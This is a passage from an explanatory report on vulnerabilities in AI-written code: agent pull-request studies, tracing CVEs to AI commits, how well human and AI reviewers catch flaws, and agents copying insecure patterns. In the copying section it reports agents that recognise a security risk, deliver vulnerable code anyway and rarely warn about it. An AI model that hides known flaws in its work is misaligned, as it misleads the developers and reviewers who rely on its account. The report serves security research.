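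Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned 7,703 files whose developers had credited an AI tool and found at least one recognized weakness in 12.1% of them. The two studies used different samples and checked different units of code. Neither has a human baseline, so even the 30% figure is compatible with AI writing safer code than people do.

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied 4,762 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular Python projects and that nobody had discussed. They ran a static scanner on each project before and after the change. In 98.53% of cases, the number of vulnerabilities the scanner found didn't change.

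This is encouraging, but some of the 98.53% of changes may still have been insecure. A change that fixes one flaw and adds another counts as having no effect, and a static scanner would miss most missing permission checks. Many of the requests were also probably too simple to affect security, since about 60% left the complexity of the code unchanged. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote 4,557 of the requests, so the result is weak evidence about other agents.

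The results depend heavily on which changes are scanned. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used the same scanner on 675 security-related agent pull requests and reported 853 findings. Some requests had many findings and others had none, but the average of more than one per request is very different from the result for undiscussed changes.

### A comparison with human pull requests

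*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares agents' code with people's, which the other repository studies do not. It covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan could check 8,933 of these for eight types of suspicious code, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one type appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's.

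The agents differed more from one another than from people as a group. The table shows results for three of the five agents.

| Author | Median lines changed | Requests with suspicious code | Requests with a password or key in the code | Merged requests later undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 96 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Codex | 63 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 10.5% |
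| People | 52 | 4.6% | 2.2% | 11.5% |

Claude Code's requests were more than nine times as long as people's, which gave them more chances to contain something suspicious. When Kraishan measured suspicious code per line instead of per request, the differences between each agent and people were negligible. Only 241 of Claude Code's requests were suitable for the check, so the 9.5% represents about 23 requests.

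The human and agent requests are also less closely matched than they appear. The human requests came from 810 projects where agents were also active, but only 9,750 of the agents' requests came from those projects. The share of requests later undone clearly includes agents' work from other projects, and the security figures appear to as well.

People may also give agents lower-risk work. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimated which code in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects came from AI, and found that AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. If the same was true of Kraishan's projects, agents could have a lower rate of flaws simply because they had fewer opportunities to create them.

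*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a similarly favorable result for ordinary bugs. When people fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file came from an AI less often than chance would predict. The pattern held for three agents and more than 60 million bug fixes. But the previous commit may have been unrelated to the bug, and most bugs aren't vulnerabilities.

All this is reasonable evidence that agents were not filling popular projects with obvious flaws in early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about permission errors, which none of Kraishan's eight types covers, or about vibe-coded platforms that nobody reviews.

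### Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI

Hanqing Zhao's project at Georgia Tech, the Vibe Security Radar, starts with vulnerabilities that people have already found and published. This avoids the problem of false alarms from scanners. According to the Vibe Security Radar's description of its method, it works in five steps:

1. It collects security advisories from public databases.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
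3. It uses the project's edit history to find which earlier commit last changed the faulty lines.
4. It checks that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author label or a bot's email address.
5. A language model examines the vulnerability and judges whether the commit really caused it.

If a coding agent adds a message filter to a program in February and a developer corrects two faulty lines of it in April, the edit history shows that those lines came from the February commit, which lists the agent as co-author. That commit might only have moved lines that someone else wrote years earlier, so attributing the flaw to the agent also requires checking whether the commit introduced them. Tracing is harder when the flaw is a missing permission check, because the fix may add new lines without changing any old ones.

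Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* linked about 18 vulnerabilities to AI-written code in the last seven months of 2025, then six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The latest available figures, which run to March 24, 2026, show 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

These figures show that AI tools have introduced serious vulnerabilities into real software. The rise from six to 35 is harder to interpret, because more developers were using coding agents and the agent they were adopting fastest may have been the easiest to detect. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, and Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that it "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. The attention on OpenClaw also contributed, since about 20 of the first 74 cases came from that project.

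### Why the count is a minimum

Zhao cites OpenClaw as an example of how the project undercounts cases. By March, OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories and appeared to be largely vibe-coded, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers had removed most traces of AI tools from its history. Zhao estimates from projects like this that the true number of cases across open-source software is five to ten times the confirmed count, or roughly 400 to 700.

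This estimate is plausible but rough. If AI wrote the faulty code behind all 300 OpenClaw advisories, the true number for that project would be 15 times the confirmed number. Other projects may keep more of their labels, which would make their multiplier lower.

The cases the project did confirm show why permission errors deserve more attention. In one, OpenClaw accepted a display name, which users can change, as proof of identity. In another, it treated an empty list of approved users as permission for everyone. A search for suspicious text patterns would be unlikely to find either mistake.

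The count also can't be turned into a failure rate. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports a total of 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, or about 0.2%. At the time, Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. Taken literally, these figures would make AI-written code more than 20 times as safe as human code, but Zhao says the low number "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality".

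There are at least two other reasons not to compare these percentages. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories in the latest figures, so they couldn't assess the rest. Many advisories also concern code written before coding agents existed, so even if AI and people wrote equally flawed code, AI's share of published vulnerabilities would lag behind its share of new commits.

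### What missing labels do to comparisons

A missing label only lowers the Vibe Security Radar's count, but in a comparison between AI and people, it also puts AI-written code in the human group. In a hypothetical example, 6% of AI-written changes and 3% of human changes contain a flaw. If 30% of the changes labeled as human are actually AI-written, the apparent human rate rises to 3.9%. AI-written changes then appear about one and a half times as likely as human changes to contain a flaw, when they are twice as likely.

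This error makes the two groups look more alike, whichever is safer. It could have affected Kraishan's results, since many people in that study may have used AI suggestions that left no trace. Labeled code may also be unusual in other ways. For example, careful teams may be more likely to keep the labels.

Labels can mislead even when present. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that a label shows that an agent took part in a commit, not that the agent wrote all the code. A person may have written the faulty line in a commit that credits an agent.

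Wang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on labels by training software to recognize AI-written code from the code itself, and Zhao's team plans to do the same. Wang's human examples date from 2008 to 2010, so no language model could have written them. But the AI examples came from recent models, so the software may partly have learned to tell old code from new. If so, it would misclassify some modern human code as AI-written. The study's finding that some types of vulnerability are more common in AI-written code should therefore be treated with caution.

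### Which comparisons are fair

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, argue that people and models should get the same instructions and have their code tested in the same environment. The people should also have experience that suits the comparison, because a model that writes more secure code than students may not outperform senior engineers.

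Many earlier studies don't meet this standard. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that severe vulnerabilities were more common in AI-written code. But the models wrote each function from a description and opening line taken from the finished human version, while the original programmers had started with a different task and presumably knew the rest of the project. In another study that Egli and Balebako discuss, one person wrote all the human code.

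Some comparisons favor AI. Mousavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave Copilot the code leading up to known vulnerabilities that people had introduced, and Copilot repeated the vulnerability only about a third of the time. But the researchers had chosen only cases where people failed, so the result doesn't show that Copilot is as safe as people. The SusVibes benchmark has the same bias.

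The unit of measurement can also change the result. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that model-written functions have about half as many lines as human-written ones. If a person and a model each leave one flaw in every 20 functions, the model will have about twice as many flaws per line. Flaws per completed task would be a fairer measure if the tasks are equally difficult.

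### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would take real tasks from a project's to-do list and randomly assign them to developers with or without a current coding agent. Random assignment would prevent people from giving agents the easier or safer work. The development tools would record whether a person or the agent wrote each line, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely on authorship labels. Some tasks would have to involve credentials, permissions and messages from strangers, or the results would have little relevance to agent platforms.

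Security experts who didn't know how the code was written would then attack it and check its permissions by hand. They would report results for all assigned tasks as well as for the working answers, which would avoid the problem with the Gmail task. The researchers would also need to count total flaws, because developers with agents may finish more tasks.

The study would have to be much larger than the existing experiments. If 5% of human changes contained a flaw, the study would need about 430 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 in each group, and more if each developer contributed many changes.

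Following the code after release would show which flaws last. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tried part of this in more than 6,000 GitHub projects. It scanned the code before and after each AI-labeled commit and checked whether new problems were still present in the latest version. Doing the same for human commits in those projects would show whether people take longer to fix AI's mistakes than their own.

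## How well code review catches the flaws

Code review is often the last check before a change is merged. In the earlier agent platform example, tests and reviewers missed 40% of new flaws. In experiments, people who reviewed code without thinking about security missed a much larger share, unless the flaw was well known. Those who looked for security problems still missed about half. In a difficult test from October 2026, the best AI reviewers missed about a quarter of the flaws, but they tended to miss the same ones.

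Reviewers usually start from a diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes. They can also open the rest of the code base, but they aren't required to.

### Experiments with human reviewers

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Most had at least three years of professional experience. One version was open to SQL injection, and the other let employees buy a negative number of vacation days, so that the company would pay them. The researchers didn't mention security until the first review was over. They then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

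| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws occur because the program trusts what a user types, and both are easy to fix. The main difference is that SQL injection is a standard textbook example, and reviewers who found it often said they had recognized it, whereas the negative vacation flaw has no familiar pattern to recognize. Permission errors on an agent platform are probably more like the negative vacation flaw, because each one depends on what that particular platform is supposed to forbid.

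The same researchers cite an early experiment as evidence that manual review isn't very effective. In it, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether better instructions help reviewers. They gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws: it could write users' personal data into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Some participants got no instructions about security, and others were told to look for vulnerabilities. Two further groups also got a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with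 only the seven that applied to this code.

| Instructions | Found the logging flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for vulnerabilities | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 46% | 68% |

The paper describes reviewers with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. With the instructions, the detection rate for both flaws combined was 54%, about four and a half times the 12% without them. That is still a very large gain from one sentence of instructions. The checklists made no clear difference, even though the short one nearly identified the two flaws.

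Some people who missed the password flaw didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and no instruction would have fixed that. Others thought security was somebody else's job. One assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment".

These rates may overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in everyday work. The participants were volunteers who knew that researchers would study their reviews, and in the second experiment more than two thirds of those who opened the page did not finish. But none of the participants knew the code base or faced consequences for a mistake, which may have lowered the rates.

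### Review in everyday projects

Developers seem to overestimate how much they think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 of them, and 105 worked on software where security matters. Only nine mentioned security when asked what they look for during code review. After the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it.

*SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security-related reviews, summarizes earlier research. In Chromium, the open-source basis of the Chrome browser, only about 1% of review comments concerned security. Researchers studying the related Chromium OS warned about tired reviewers and about "tangled" changes, which mix several unrelated edits. Across 3,126 open-source projects, those with thorough reviews tended to have fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference. Careful teams may be better at everything, so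 this doesn't prove that thorough review prevented vulnerabilities.

Reviewers in real projects often miss SQL injection, according to one of the studies that *SeRe* summarizes, although it was the easy flaw to find in the experiment. The experiment put the whole faulty query on one page. In a real project, a visitor's text may enter the program in one file and reach the database in another, and the change under review may include only one of those files.

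The size of changes is a particular problem with coding agents. The people in both experiments read 160 lines or fewer, while the median Claude Code pull request in Kraishan's data changed 495 lines. People would probably catch fewer of the flaws in changes three times as long.

### How much attention agents' changes get

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Kraishan, most of them from mid-2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, read the matches, and identified 1,293 whose main purpose was security, such as fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check.

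The agents' security requests were open for a median of almost four hours before someone merged or closed them, compared with less than seven minutes for their other requests. Security requests also drew more comments, an average of 2.5 compared with one.

| Agent | Median time to decision, security | Median time to decision, other | Merged, security | Merged, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 87% | 86% |
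| Cursor | 1.1 hours | 53 minutes | 76% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 59% | 74% |
| Devin | 24 hours | 7.7 hours | 52% | 56% |
| Copilot | 18 hours | 13 hours | 50% | 56% |

Nobody can properly review a substantial change in one minute. However, Codex wrote about two thirds of the pull requests, and developers start Codex from their own tools, so they may have read the code before the pull request existed. A single project also accounts for 8,913 of the 33,596 requests, so one team's habits weigh heavily on the overall median. Much of this code probably entered the projects without a second person studying it, but the timings don't show how much of it the developers themselves had read.

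The long waits are equally hard to interpret, since a request that is open for a day may have had ten minutes of attention.

Maintainers merged 61.5% of the agents' security requests on which they reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other requests and 79.2% of people's security requests in some of the same projects. Most of the gap between the agents' two kinds of request disappears when Siddiq and colleagues compare requests with descriptions of similar length. Among requests with short or medium-length descriptions, maintainers merged about 86% of the security requests and 84% of the others. They were stricter about security only when descriptions were long, merging 53% of the security requests and 60% of the others, but three quarters of the security requests were in that group. Description length is a crude measure of the size of a change, but the result suggests that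 maintainers were reacting to long, complicated requests more than to the subject of security.

### What reviewers reject

Slow or strict review is useful only if reviewers reject the flawed changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* searched the same collection more narrowly and found 675 security-related pull requests. A static scanner raised at least one new alert on 104 of them.

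The scanner flagged 51 of the 354 merged requests (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). If maintainers had been filtering out the kinds of flaws it detects, it should have flagged merged requests less often than rejected ones. This is weak evidence of poor review, because many alerts are harmless and maintainers may have been right to ignore them. But it does suggest that most maintainers weren't running such a scanner or weren't acting on its results.

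The rejected requests did contain more alerts in total, because some had very many, including one with 109. Such requests also distort the list of recurring weaknesses. The most common alert, with 306 of the 853 findings, was for search patterns that a crafted input can make extremely slow, but 289 of those were in rejected Copilot requests. Path traversal, which lets a visitor reach files outside their permitted folder, is a better example of what gets through review, since at least 57 of its 87 alerts were in merged requests.

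The reasons for rejection also give little information about security. Maintainers gave no explanation for 39% of the rejected requests, and another 12% closed after inactivity. About 11% introduced bugs or broke existing features, 6% were poorly designed, 4% failed tests or had too few, and 4% broke style rules. None of the 14 categories of reasons is specific to vulnerabilities, although some of the bugs may have been vulnerabilities. A project's rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how well its reviewers catch security flaws.

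### AI reviewers

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 265 real code changes that had introduced a vulnerability. The changes came from nine widely used projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and curl, and the median change touched four files and 173 lines. Each model got the diff, the developer's description of the change and the rest of the code base, but no hint that anything was wrong.

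To confirm that each change had introduced a flaw, the researchers usually ran an attack on the program before the change, after it, and after the later repair. The attack had to work on the second version and fail on the other two. People judged the 48 cases that this method couldn't settle.

| Model | Flaws found | Findings per change | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78% | 3.1 | 12.6 |
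| GPT-6 sol | 76% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | 3.6 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 56% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32% | 2.2 | 11.5 |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. Their results are impressive, because whatever checks these projects had at the time missed all 265 flaws. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost an estimated 44 cents, cheap enough to run on every change. Models have also improved quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

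But somebody eventually noticed all 265 flaws, and those that nobody has noticed yet may be harder to find. The projects also differ from most agent platforms in that they are written in C, C++ and Rust, and nearly half of the flaws were mistakes in handling memory. The models found an average of 73% of the memory flaws but only 52% of the logic errors. A missing permission check is a logic error, so 52% is probably the better guide for agent platforms.

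The models also did worse when a flaw involved several files. They found about 70% of the flaws that a reviewer could explain from one file, and 39% of those that involved five or more.

### Right file, wrong flaw

A model got credit only if it explained what was wrong. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to curl left the program pointing at memory it had already released, which an attacker might exploit. All eight models reported something in that file, but four reported that the program never released the memory, which is a much milder bug, and OpenAI's three models reported a logic error.

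*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) draws the same distinction between deciding that a change is vulnerable and identifying the vulnerability. Yang and colleagues report that AI reviewers in its benchmark often blocked a change without identifying its flaw.

A wrong diagnosis may still help by leading a developer to the right file, where they notice the real problem. It may also lead them to fix the wrong thing and merge the change with more confidence. The second outcome seems more likely with coding agents, since an agent may fix only what the report describes.

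Looser scoring would have overstated how well the models find flaws. The researchers also had each model review a version of every change with the flaw removed. If any report about the right file had counted as a success, the models would have been credited with finding the flaw in 75% of these repaired versions.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models being tested, also served as the judge that compared the models' explanations with the real flaws. This seems to have made little difference. A second judge agreed with it on 97% of the reports, and switching judges changed only seven of Opus's own 265 results.

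### False alarms

The test doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody checked whether the models' other findings were real. But the top four models reported at least one problem in 83% to 97% of their reviews of repaired code, so a team couldn't block every change that such a model flags without blocking nearly all changes.

Someone has to read all these findings. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 contain a flaw, as in the earlier example. At the test's rates, it would catch 37 of the flaws and report about 2,200 problems, or about 60 for every flaw it caught. The real number of reports may be much lower, because the prompt asked for every plausible failure and all the changes in the test came from code where a security flaw had occurred. Some of the other findings would also be worth fixing. Even so, reading the output could easily cost more than the 44 cents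 it takes to produce it.

OpenAI's Codex Security found 48% of the flaws, while an ordinary review using the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 sol, found 56%. Codex Security also reported fewer problems per change (1.2 instead of 1.7), and when it missed a flaw, it usually reported nothing at all. Reporting less may be sensible for a tool that people use every day, but the test can't measure how many false alarms Codex Security avoided.

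Anthropic's Defending Code, by contrast, raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate from 74% to 82% on the 260 changes it finished, catching 20 more flaws. Findings per change rose from 2.5 to 8.4, or about 77 extra findings for each extra flaw caught. The typical cost rose about tenfold.

Static scanners have a similar problem. *SeRe* cites research in which combined scanners caught more vulnerabilities than single ones, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant.

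### Whether a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer helps only if they catch flaws that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 out of 100 flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 flaws the first one missed, leaving 9. If they both miss the same flaws, the second review finds nothing new and all 30 remain.

Whether two reviewers miss the same flaws could decide whether security debt grows or shrinks on the example platform. After coding agents tripled its volume of code, the platform had 150 new flaws a month, and its maintainers fixed 20 old ones. One reviewer who misses 30% of flaws would let 45 new ones through each month. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut that to 13 or 14 if their misses were independent, and the debt would shrink. If both had the same blind spots, 45 would still get through, and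 the debt would grow by 25 a month. To keep the debt level, the second reviewer would have to catch 25 of the 45 flaws that the first one missed, or 56%.

The results from Yang and colleagues show how close AI reviewers come to that.

| First reviewer | Flaws it missed | Second reviewer | How many of those the second found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol | 63 | GPT-5.6 sol, an older OpenAI model | 4 (6%) |
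| GPT-5.6 sol | 117 | The same model in Codex Security | 9 (8%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68 | The same model in Defending Code | 31 (46%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 58 | GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together | 31 (53%) |

Adding an older model from the same company was almost useless. Adding two strong models from other companies helped a lot, but they would have found more, about 54 of Grok's 58 misses, if the models' mistakes had been unrelated. The same model can also give a useful second opinion if it follows a more thorough procedure. Claude Opus 5.5 found nearly half of its own misses this way, but the procedure also produced all those extra findings.

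Adding more reviewers to a few strong models catches few additional flaws. The three leading models together missed 27 of the 265 flaws, and all eight together missed 23. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the eight would be expected to miss fewer than one. The models may have learned from similar data, or these 23 flaws may be very hard to find. Some may also be errors in the test. Defending Code found six of the 22 it reviewed, so at least some of them can be found.

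Yang and colleagues didn't test how well a model reviews its own code. A model will probably miss its own flaw in review if it lacks the information to recognize the danger, but a second look may be enough if it had that information and failed to use it when writing the code. Kabanov found signs of the second kind of mistake, and a separate review step improved the results in those tests.

Pairing a model with a static scanner should reduce the overlap for flaws with a recognizable pattern, because a scanner applies the same rules even when there is a more striking bug nearby. Pairing is less promising for missing permission checks, which scanners rarely detect and may also be among the harder flaws for models to find.

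People and models may be the most complementary pair of reviewers. The best models found three quarters of the flaws in the test, all of which had got past the projects' own checks. Nobody has shown here that people catch what the best models miss. Even if they do, they won't for long if they stop reading carefully once an AI has approved a change, like the participant who expected a separate security assessment.

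Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. Yang and colleagues cite research that found the framing of a pull request's description can bias an AI's security review. Coding agents usually write these descriptions. A confident statement that the input "is already validated" could mislead several models, as well as a tired human reviewer. Reviewing the code before reading the description would be an easy precaution.

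### Flaws that a single change doesn't reveal

Some flaws are hard to see in a diff because they depend on code the diff doesn't include. One of the 265 changes was to Wasmtime, a program that runs untrusted code in a sandbox. It changed which kind of number a function took as input, but older code outside the diff still passed the previous kind, so the function could use the wrong table of data. Each edited line could look correct, so a reviewer had to find the code that called the function to catch the mistake.

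OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings had the same weakness. The diff for a new setting doesn't show the list, and a reviewer who doesn't know the list exists has no reason to look for it.

Access to the whole code base helps with such flaws, but some mistakes aren't in the code base. Moltbook's missing access rule belonged in its database configuration. If developers configure a database through its provider's website, those settings never appear in a pull request, so even a perfect reviewer of every change would approve an insecure site. Code review also can't catch the mistake when someone installs OpenClaw and accidentally exposes its gateway to the internet.

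A change can also be safe when it is reviewed and become unsafe later. This could happen to the search page on Vonk's website if the library it relies on changed. The pull request for the library update might show only a new version number.

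## How existing flaws are copied into new code

A flaw that gets past review becomes part of the code that agents read before they write more. Coding agents imitate the code around them, so they are more likely to leave out a safety check if similar code in the project lacks it. The best evidence comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, in which Chenhao Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the existing code. The effect was small when agents could ignore that code and large when they had to work with it.

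### New applications beside insecure ones

In the first experiment, agents had to write 96 web backends (24 applications in four frameworks each). The project also contained up to five finished, unrelated applications. In one version these applications were secure, in another they had vulnerabilities of types that the new application could also have, and in a third there were none. The prompt mentioned neither the existing applications nor security.

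The researchers measured each agent's secure-and-correct rate. The gap between contexts is the rate beside secure code minus the rate beside insecure code. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Some entries are differences between published figures, so they may be off by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

| Model | Insecure neighbors instead of none | Secure neighbors instead of none | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
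| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent made 288 attempts in each version, so a loss of 2.1 points is about six attempts and could be due to chance. But all three agents did worse beside insecure code and better beside secure code. On average, the gain from secure code was slightly larger than the loss from insecure code.

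### Similar code in real projects

The second experiment used five open-source projects in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. For each of 20 known memory flaws, the researchers removed the code that had contained it and asked an agent to write the missing part from a short description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the flaw no longer crashed it.

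One task came from OpenSC, a program that works with smart cards. The agent had to add an identifier to the end of a file path, and safe code first checks that there is room for it. Another file in the project did almost the same job, with the check in one version of the task and without it in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions and included the check only when the file did.

All five models tested did worse when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell the most, from 91% to 42%.

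The researchers think the effect was larger here because agents had to study the surrounding code to do the task. Their choice of tasks must also have contributed. They started with 1,507 known flaws, of which 804 had been fixed by changing a single function. Only 253 of those had closely similar code elsewhere in the project, and the researchers picked the final 20 by hand from about 50 they reviewed. The 35-point gap is therefore an estimate for changes where the project contains something obvious to copy. The experiment also had no neutral version, so the gap can't be separated into harm from bad examples and help from good ones.

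*A.S.E 2.0* found a smaller effect of the same kind in tasks built from real CVEs. Adding one insecure example to the model's context raised the share of working but exploitable answers by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context also included the correct safeguard. Adding the same amount of irrelevant code raised it by only 0.6 points, so the increase came mostly from the example's content. About half of the 145 tasks came from projects that already contained such an example.

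Unlike some other tests, *SoK* (2025) found that models reproduced flaws no less often when shown the patched version of a function than when shown the vulnerable one. The 200 functions it used were short and came without the rest of the project, so the models had no conventions to follow, which may explain the difference.

Models can also repeat flaws that aren't in the project, and cleaning up the project wouldn't prevent these. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven older models on code where developers had once made mistakes, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones.

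### Which flaws spread

Agents mostly copy flaws that fit the task they are doing. When the neighboring applications had only types of vulnerability that didn't apply to the new one, the ETH researchers saw small, inconsistent changes in its flaws. When they made the neighbors insecure in a single CWE class, flaws of that class increased and others hardly changed. The largest increases were in poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting. So bad code doesn't seem to make agents careless in general. An unsafe search page may lead agents to write more unsafe pages, but there is little reason to expect it to weaken password storage.

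Five insecure neighboring examples did more harm than one, and five secure ones did more good, at least when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style.

Permission checks are difficult because the rule is often in one place while bad examples are in many. In one *A.S.E 2.0* task, models had to write the code that changes a patient's record in OpenEMR, a medical records program. The required permission appeared only in a distant file, and similar pages had misleading checks or none. Models given only the page they were editing wrote no secure version in 18 attempts. With code found by search methods, they wrote at most three secure versions in 18 attempts, because the searches favored the similar pages without checks. When the researchers supplied the rule and the code around it, 12 of 18 attempts were secure.

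Agents that search a project for themselves have the same problem. They came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs, but on tasks where the project contained an insecure example, they came across that example in 43% to 51%. Even when they saw the safeguard, they ignored it in 41% of runs.

### What instructions change

The ETH researchers repeated their tests with three kinds of instruction. One told agents to follow the project's structure and style, another warned them not to bring in bugs from existing code, and a third reminded them to follow security best practices.

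| Instruction in the C and C++ tests | Gap across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| Warning about existing bugs, or security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

Asking an agent to match the existing style, which most teams would consider good practice, doubled GLM 5.3's loss beside insecure neighboring code in the web tests, from 4.5 to 9 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighboring code, so it is still good advice for a project whose existing code is secure.

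The warning weakened both effects compared with the style instruction. Agents apparently relied less on existing code in general, rather than separating good code from bad. In the web tests, the warning returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached without neighbors but did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's loss.

The security reminder helped more broadly. In the C and C++ tests, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 91% to 100% when the nearby code was secure and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure. Replacing the insecure code with secure code, without a reminder, raised the rate from 42% to 91%. For that model, replacing the insecure code produced roughly twice the gain of adding a reminder, though a reminder takes one sentence and a cleanup may take weeks.

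### Agents can often name the flaws they copy

After agents had written vulnerable code in the C and C++ tests, the researchers asked them whether it contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the exact flaw in 75.8% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. When they handed over the code, however, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned about the flaw in only 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9% and the other three models in none.

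In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers also asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 75% to 79% of cases, it said it was following other code with a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own behavior isn't always accurate, but this explanation fits the experiment, in which changing that other code changed the result.

These recognition rates show that missing knowledge isn't the main problem. They are less informative about how well self-review would work in practice, because the researchers questioned only agents whose code was vulnerable. An agent that reported a bug every time, whether or not there was one, would also score well.

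Agents sometimes notice a security risk while working and deliver the insecure code anyway. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 434 runs that had produced a vulnerability and found that the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk in 90 of them (21%).

### From one change to many

The ETH researchers warn that code bases could become less secure over time. This is an inference, because each of their tests covers a single change. It is plausible, but agents also copy secure code, and the code they write in an insecure project is often more secure than the code already there.

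GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 9% beside secure code and 58% beside insecure code. A rough calculation from these results can assume that every failure is a flaw, that the failure rate rises linearly with the share of similar code that has the flaw, and that nobody fixes any flaws.

| Existing similar code with the flaw | New code with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 34% |
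| 100% | 58% |

Under these assumptions, the share of such code that has the flaw settles at about 18%, whether the project starts above or below that level. It would settle at 9% if the agent always wrote as it does beside secure code, so copying doubles the long-run share. The number of flaws keeps rising even after the share settles, because the project keeps growing. Copying would probably have a smaller effect on ordinary changes, since the researchers chose tasks with something to copy.

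### Experiments with repeated edits

The clearest evidence that code becomes less secure as a model repeatedly revises it comes from a test of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure programs and had the model "improve" each one ten times in a row, without human correction between rounds. The average number of vulnerabilities per program grew from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, compared with 38 for requests for better security.

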